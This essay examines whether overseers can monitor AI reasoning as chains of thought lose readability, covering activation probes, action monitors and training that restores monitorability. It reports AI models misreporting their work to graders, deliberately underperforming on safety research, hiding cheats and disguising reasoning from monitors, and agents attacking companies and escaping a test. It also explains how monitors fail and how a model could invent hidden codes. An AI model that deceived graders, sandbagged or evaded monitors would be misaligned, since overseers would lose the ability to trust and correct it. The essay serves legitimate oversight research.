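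The method is approximate. It describes concepts mainly through single tokens, although many important ideas need several, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. It also produces a list of words without showing much about how they relate. For example, "secretly" could describe the model's own plan or the model's opinion of somebody else's plan.

Both methods depend on the model having learned a language. The description method starts with copies of a language model, and the word method needs a vocabulary to rank. On AlphaZero, the word method would produce a list of chess moves. One could train a separate language model to describe the activations of an agent like AlphaZero, but someone would first have to supply example descriptions. People could write these for chess positions, but to describe a pattern that matches no human idea, they would first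 have to do something like Schut and colleagues' work.

If a language model reasons in its activations instead of in text, as Coconut does, the methods might still work, because the activations would come from a network that had learned to use words. Neither study shows how well they would work on long chains of latent steps. Describing 10,000 such steps at 500 tokens each would again take 5 million tokens.

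### What actions reveal

In *action monitoring*, a person or another model checks an agent's messages, commands and results. This requires no access to the agent's internals, so it applies equally to a chatbot, a robot or a chess program. It can catch an agent that deletes a file without permission or changes the tests it is supposed to pass. A developer can also require approval for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, whatever the agent's reasons.

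Some dishonesty is visible in a model's actions. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (short stored commands). It used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. Anyone comparing that statement with what the model did could see that it was false. The activation descriptions suggested that the model added the line to mislead whoever graded the work.

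At other times the same actions could have different explanations. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to give 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used it but reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. From the record alone, an overseer might conclude that the model had made up a result. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on that answer, and a separate analysis supported this explanation. The model should still have reported the conflict, but a developer who knows the cause can look for a better fix.

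Monitors that have access only to actions missed much of the cheating in OpenAI's programming study, and they have particular trouble when the agent has done nothing wrong yet. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, as a developer would want, and gave reasons that didn't mention a test. But according to the activation descriptions, it thought the scenario had been constructed to manipulate it, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

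Deliberate underperformance is also hard to see, because bad work has many innocent causes. In OpenAI's matched test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on apparent safety research and 16% on capabilities work. Suppose a developer wanted to detect a gap of that size and could treat each requirement as a separate trial. With n requirements of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be

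√((0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) / n) = √(0.2244 / n)

For a gap of 0.06 to equal 1.96 standard errors, n has to be about 240. Even then, a comparison would miss a real gap of that size about half the time. In a single session, underperformance would just look like mediocre work. Outcomes can reveal it, but only over many tasks, and only if someone suspects it and prepares a fair comparison.

How much an overseer can learn from an agent's actions depends largely on whether someone can check the result. AlphaProof's proofs can be checked, so they need almost no other monitoring. At the other extreme, the actions of an agent like the quiet paperclip manufacturer would look ordinary until very late.

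### Monitors for an agent that keeps learning

All the activation methods depend on the network's weights. An agent like the one Silver and Sutton describe keeps changing its weights as it learns, so a probe may end up measuring the wrong part of its activations.

Suppose activations with some dangerous property score 4 on average on a monitor whose alarm goes off at 3. If further training turns the direction that carries this property by an angle θ, the average score falls to 4 × cos θ. The average is still above the threshold at 30 degrees (3.46) but below it at 45 degrees (2.83). The number of false alarms might stay the same, so the people running the monitor could easily take the lack of real alarms as a sign that the dangerous property is absent.

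There is some evidence that activation methods can still work after further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their description systems transfer well between versions of a model with different later training, although they didn't study this carefully. Anthropic often trains a system on an early version of a model and then uses it on others in the same family. These results are encouraging for ordinary updates, but those versions share most of their training, and an agent that learned from its own experience for years might change much more.

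Training can also change these readings, which is a reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Afterwards, words expressing reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in its activations while it was still reading the user's message. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its activations. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so in this case the readings and the behaviour had changed together. A developer would have to check that the readings still matched the behaviour after each new kind of training.

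The Sokoban study comes closest to following an agent as it learns. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that its plans became easier to read at about the time it began to benefit from extra thinking. But they trained new probes at each stage. Their results suggest that researchers can keep finding the agent's plans if they update their tools, but don't show how long an old probe would have kept working.

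A fairly simple test would show how well a probe keeps working as an agent learns. A developer could train a probe on the January version of the agent and leave it unchanged. Each month, the developer would run the same recorded situations through the newest version and compare the old probe with one trained that month. If the accuracy of both fell from 95% to 70%, the property they detect would have become harder to read. If only the old probe's accuracy fell, the developer would know how often to replace it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the description method to differences between activations, which might help explain what had changed.

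The monthly check would be hard to do for some properties. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to rely on indirect signs, such as the effect of more realistic questions. Overseers would have to repeat those experiments for each version. If the agent had learned to do something new and dangerous, the situations recorded in January might not cover it.

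Developers could make this easier by updating the agent in steps. The version in use would stay fixed for, say, a month, while a copy learned from its experience. The copy would replace it only after passing the tests again, so every safety test would apply to the version people were using. The agent would adapt more slowly, which gives up part of what Silver and Sutton want, though it could still keep notes from day to day.

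With today's models, investigators can rerun a saved transcript through the same network and examine the activations. If the agent has learned since the incident, they would also need a copy of its weights from that time. A network with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so a year of daily copies would take up 730 terabytes. A large company could afford that for one agent, but not for a million agents that each learned separately, unless it found a way to store only the changes.

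A safety case like Schulz's has the same weakness, because further learning could change what the agent can do without a chain of thought or what a monitor can detect in one. The developer would therefore need new evidence on both.

### What could replace the trace

The table lists what overseers could still use for each purpose that written reasoning serves today.

| Purpose | If the words drift | If reasoning moves into activations | If there was never any text |
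|---|---|---|---|
| Catching reward hacking in training | Checks on results, probes for known cheats, and text monitors for as long as they can follow the wording | Checks on results, probes at every step, and activation descriptions for a small sample | Checks on results, and probes for concepts that researchers have already identified |
| Stopping harmful actions in use | Action monitors, approval for risky actions, and probes | The same, without help from the text | Action monitors and approval for risky actions, plus the search record if the agent has one |
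| Checking what a test measured | Activation methods that look for signs of test awareness | The same methods, if they still work on latent steps | Comparisons of behaviour in artificial and realistic settings |
| Investigating an incident | Action records, activations, and text that specialists may learn to interpret | Action records, and activations if the developer kept the right weights | Action records, replays, and slow studies like those of AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent |
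| Supporting a safety case | Evidence that a monitor still detects dangerous plans despite the new wording | Strict limits on what the agent can do, plus activation monitors with recent tests | Strict limits on what the agent can do, and results that people or programs can check |

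## Whether developers can and will keep reasoning readable

Developers have good reason to keep written reasoning informative if they can, because its substitutes give overseers less information, take much more work or apply only to some agents. Two papers from 2026 suggest that training can make a chain of thought more informative and repair some earlier damage. Companies may not use such training, though, because a company that gives up readable reasoning keeps the savings and shares the extra risk with everyone else.

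### Rewarding a chain of thought for predicting the output

Asking a model to show its work is the easiest thing to try. However, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* highlights an odd result from OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra seemed unable to make itself easier to monitor when a prompt asked it to.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose training the model instead, with a reward that is high when the chain of thought makes the output easier to predict. They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

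I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A half the time and B half the time, so the prompt alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the chain of thought predicts the answer correctly 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the chain of thought carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. It would carry 0 bits if it predicted the answer correctly only half the time.

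During training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The procedure then compares how likely each output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains in the group:

reward = log₂ [ p(output | its own chain) / average of p(output | each chain) ]

In the example, a group might contain two chains, one pointing to A and one to B. Answer A has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, an average of 0.5. A response that points to A and answers A earns log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85, while one that points to A and answers B earns log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53, the same as before. In practice the procedure also divides the reward by the length of the output, so that a model can't earn more by writing a longer one.

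The mutual-information reward works quite differently from rewarding a chain of thought for looking harmless. Suppose a model writes that it will solve a programming problem properly, then submits code that passes only the tests it can see. A monitor that reads the reasoning would approve, and rewarding that approval is how Baker and colleagues' agent learned to hide its cheating. The mutual-information reward would be low, because the honest-sounding text made the cheat less likely than a frank description would have. The model can get a higher reward by admitting the cheat or by doing the honest work it described. Training involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

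Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning, as OpenAI tries to do, may not be enough to keep it readable. A model bases its output on its chain of thought, so a harmless-looking chain can make a harmless-looking output more likely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* explains that rewarding the output therefore also reinforces the chain. This is a reason to train for readability, not only to avoid harming it.

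A chain of thought can score high and still lack the information a monitor needs. Suppose a prompt can lead to eight equally likely programs, with an honest and a cheating version of each of four layouts. A chain of thought that identified the exact program would carry 3 bits. One that revealed only the layout would carry 2 bits, but a monitor couldn't use them to detect cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove more generally that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output to help a monitor, but that this may not be enough, because the information may be irrelevant to what the monitor is checking for.

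The model could also invent a code that no outside reader would notice. Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, the model could score well by writing "certainly" before every cheat and "surely" before every honest solution.

### Three damaged models

Eight months later, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) added a safeguard against such codes. It limits how far the model can change the output it gives after a particular chain of thought, so the text keeps roughly the meaning it had before training. This makes a new code harder to develop, but it would not remove one the model had already learned. The new version also focuses on the least informative three quarters of the chains, so the model can't raise its average just by improving those that are already informative.

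The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The first, a small model with 7 billion parameters, had learned to cheat at programming while a monitor read its reasoning. The researchers gave it two tests for each problem and held back a third test to check whether its program worked.

| Result | Damaged model | New reward without the safeguard | New reward with the safeguard |
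|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that worked | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs it flagged by mistake | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Out of 1,000 programs, the damaged model would get about 850 cheats past the monitor, while the model trained with the safeguard would get about 170 past it. A model trained without the safeguard would get only about 50 past, but the monitor would raise about 180 false alarms instead of 30, and far fewer of the programs would work. Most of the improvement came from the model writing honest plans and following them, rather than confessing. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

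The second model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter reasoning under a length penalty. Another model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. On hard science questions, the penalty had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Anwar and colleagues say their training recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results for this model.

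For the third result, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that would read its reasoning and shut the model down if it found any plans to conceal defects. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model learned to disguise it anyway. It denied a known defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, it denied defects in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The share of conversations with a lie that the monitor missed fell from about 34% to under 2%. The model still lied far more often than before it was trained on the documents, when the rate was 0.7%. When the new training was done without the safeguard, the model stopped lying altogether,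 so the safeguard also preserved some bad behaviour.

The method also helped with an undamaged model. On three collections of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from a partial chain of thought whether the response would be safe. Simple probes of the model's activations improved too, which suggests that a developer would not have to choose between the two kinds of monitoring. However, the chains often became longer. In one test of ethical judgements, they more than doubled in length, while the share with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, a change within the margin of error.

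These are small or medium-sized models with known, deliberately created faults. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, or that it would hold in a strong agent whose reasoning had deteriorated during ordinary training. They did check whether the training had the unwelcome side effect of giving the model more control over its reasoning, and found no meaningful increase on the science questions after adjusting for length.

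Astra would be a harder case because it can do so much without writing. The reward might get such a model to write down a decision it had reached in its activations. That would let a monitor block a theft, but it would not show how the model had arrived at the idea. OpenAI says it is investigating better activation monitors and training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment. Pachocki is hopeful about both, and suggests training monitors to read the chain of thought and the activations together.

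### Agents with no chain of thought

The method needs a chain of thought that influences what the agent does. Suppose someone attached a language model to an agent like AlphaZero and had the model write a paragraph before every move. If the agent ignored the paragraph, the probability of a given move would be the same after any paragraph in the group. The reward would always be log₂ 1 = 0, so the training would have nothing to improve. A developer could redesign the agent so that its decisions depended on the text, but the result would be a different agent that might perform worse.

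A separate language model could learn to predict the agent's moves and report them in English. This would give an overseer some warning, but a correct prediction that the agent will sacrifice its queen doesn't explain why the agent chose that move.

Silver and Sutton's mixed design, in which a language model works with a world model, looks more promising. Before deciding, the health assistant could write its world model's prediction into its chain of thought, for example that going to the gym would lower the user's resting heart rate by three beats a minute. The developer could then reward chains of thought that made the recommendation easier to predict. But a chain containing only "I will recommend the gym" would also score well. An overseer most needs to know what the agent plans to do over the next few months, so the predicted output would have to include all those later actions.

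This training would be hardest to apply to the stream of real experience that Silver and Sutton want. The February experiments compared 16 responses to each prompt. A language model can answer a mathematics problem 16 times in a few minutes, but a health assistant can't repeat the same spring with the same user 16 times. The developer would need a simulated user, and the chain of thought might then predict the agent's behaviour well only in the simulation.

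### Who pays and who benefits

Longer reasoning takes more computing power and time, and even a small difference in length adds up for a company that answers millions of requests a day. In the earlier example of the monitorability tax, the model that was easier to monitor used 50% more computation. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's November study lists the wish to save computing power as one reason reasoning has become less transparent.

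Recurrent depth appeals to companies for the same reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a way to use less computing power per prompt at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Every extra round adds computation to each token, so any saving has to come from writing fewer tokens or using a smaller network. If it comes from writing fewer tokens, the same change that saves the customer money also leaves the overseer less to read.

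The safety benefit of readable reasoning, by contrast, goes largely to other people. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked another company, Hugging Face. Imagine five developers that can each keep reasoning readable for $50 million a year. Each one that does so reduces the expected cost of accidents by $20 million for each of the five and by $100 million for the rest of the world. If all five take part, each pays $50 million and gains $100 million. But any one of them could drop out, save $50 million and lose only $20 million. All five might therefore drop out, even though this would leave them all worse off.

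Many of Astra's critics worry about this race. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article, accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of starting it. People at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already discussed similar techniques, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which summarizes The Information's report. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says that exaggeration could intensify the race, because rivals who believe OpenAI has already abandoned readable reasoning may see little point in preserving their own. Pachocki himself has warned of a race into unmonitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

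Developers do have some incentives to keep reasoning readable. They use chains of thought to find faults in their own training, and a company whose agents ignore their limits may be the first to suffer. Pachocki also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If he is right, a company that could still read its models' reasoning might be able to train and release stronger models sooner. These private benefits make the problem milder than the numerical example suggests, but they are uncertain and come late, while companies pay for computing power every month. Customers can't do much to correct the problem either, because companies usually hide the full reasoning from them.

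### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has made several commitments, none of which includes a number. In a passage of its Astra system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI says that it remains "committed to maintaining monitorability". It also warns there that similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". RBC-Ukraine reports an assurance that OpenAI does not plan to switch completely to hidden forms of reasoning.

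Nobody can tell from these commitments whether the further decline in GPT-6.2 Astra is acceptable. An outsider would need to know how large a decline is too large, which tests and monitors count, and what happens when a model fails. Averages could also hide a serious problem. If a model scored 0.80 on each of 13 evaluations and then fell to zero on the one about sabotage, its average would still be 0.74, which would satisfy a promise to stay above 0.70.

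OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results only for as long as monitoring matters to its safety strategy. It could therefore stop reporting when the results are most worrying, although stopping would itself be a warning sign.

OpenAI could argue that readability matters less if a model is well aligned, meaning it reliably tries to do what people would want. The system card describes alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer. Giving up some readability would be reasonable if a company could establish a model's alignment without reading its reasoning. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's main evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitoring its chain of thought. If a model is less readable, its developer needs stronger evidence of other kinds, such as tests of the model's actions or activations.

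Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 who had raised concerns about the legibility of its models and the causes of the Hugging Face attack. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two authors of the 2025 paper on monitorability, and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dispute may make other employees more reluctant to object if monitorability falls again.

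### Standards, reports and courts

A shared rule would reduce the competitive pressure because no company would lose customers by being the only one to follow it. Pachocki wants voluntary frameworks to develop into "widely mandated safety bars" that AI systems must meet before developers continue to scale them. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until the bars exist. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), he also told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organizations. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called for legislation.

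This request is notable because it comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, but it also moves part of the responsibility away from OpenAI, which could publish a limit for its own models without waiting for a law. Pachocki's reason for not stopping is that society will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous systems that others build.

Proposals for disclosure are more specific than proposals for limits. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give outside researchers access to chains of thought and to publish four indicators: whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought improves the monitor's performance. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four. Sheffield and colleagues have also proposed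 that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow, and developed their measure of opaque serial depth for this purpose.

Europe has gone furthest towards making such reports official. According to The Next Web, under the European Union's code of practice, developers file the kind of report that Korbak and colleagues recommended with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. A regulator that received these filings for several models in a row could see a decline that customers would miss, though a duty to report a decline is much weaker than a duty to prevent it.

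US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). For today's models, the most useful evidence would often be the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. For an agent that reasons in its activations, a rule requiring developers to keep evidence would have to cover the network's weights at the time of the incident.

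*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, Lawfare, November 2026) argues that AI undermines accountability if nobody can monitor it, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. The article places the Hugging Face attack among a series of incidents in 2026: OpenAI's agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test and hacked several companies.

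Their concern has practical consequences because the law often treats an accident differently from a deliberate act, and liability often depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could show that many agents knew they were exceeding their task. If similar reasoning had appeared earlier in training, it would help establish whether the developer should have expected trouble. An injured company with only a log of actions would find both points much harder to prove.

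Liability could push developers toward readable reasoning or away from it. A company might keep readable records to show that it had been careful. It might also prefer a design that left no record of its agents' intentions, since such a record could be used against it in court. A law could reduce this temptation by placing the burden of proof on developers that choose designs overseers can't read.

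### The case against banning latent reasoning

A ban on latent reasoning would give up some benefits, such as small looped models that match much larger ordinary ones. Cheaper models could reach people who can't afford the best ones today. But the known gains for language models are still modest, so a temporary limit would give up little until someone shows that latent reasoning can do much more.

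The limit would be hard to write. Suppose a regulator capped opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues measure it, at 10,000 steps. The 100-layer network from earlier would pass with 8,300. A version that ran half its layers twice would fail with 12,450, and so would an ordinary 150-layer network without loops. The cap would treat the two deeper networks alike, as it should if depth is the problem. But it would do little about unwritten reasoning that comes from better prediction, and a model whose chain of thought had turned to gibberish would still pass.

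Such a cap would also rule out much of the research that Silver and Sutton propose if it applied to every AI system. A planner that searches through thousands of imagined actions in a world model may produce no readable text until it has finished. The cap would prohibit AlphaZero, even though a chess program is harmless. It would also prohibit the system that Ineffable Intelligence plans to build, whatever safety measures its developers took. A narrower rule could apply only to general-purpose agents that act outside a simulation. Researchers could then continue to study experiential agents, but they would have to solve the oversight problem before releasing one.

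A regulator could instead set a standard for oversight and leave the design to the developer. It might require a developer to show that its monitors detect certain kinds of sabotage, whether they read text, activations or actions. This would allow new designs and also catch an ordinary language model that had become hard to monitor. But people can test only for misbehaviour they have thought of, and a model may recognize the test. So a limit on depth could still be useful as a warning sign, and a developer that exceeded it would have to provide more evidence before release.

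### Testing the method and the promises

OpenAI could test whether mutual-information training works on a leading model by starting with one that ordinary training had made harder to monitor. One copy would get mutual-information training and another the same amount of ordinary training. OpenAI would then put both through a long period of reinforcement learning, recording their performance and the length of their reasoning throughout. Afterwards, a separate team would try to get each copy to misbehave without being caught by monitors that had played no part in the training. If the first copy stayed easier to monitor, with similar performance and reasoning length, developers would have a practical way to make such models easier to monitor again. If the advantage disappeared, they would have to repeat the mutual-information training after each stage of training, and it might eventually stop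 working.

Companies will show whether they are committed to readable reasoning when preserving it hurts their business. A developer could publish a requirement before training its next model, for example that a monitor must catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts while flagging no more than 1% of honest work. With 400 sabotage attempts, the standard error at a 90% catch rate would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points, so an outside auditor could easily distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one. If a model failed and the company delayed or retrained it while a competitor released a stronger one, that would be good evidence that the commitment was real. If the company weakened the requirement instead, regulators would have a strong reason to set one themselves.
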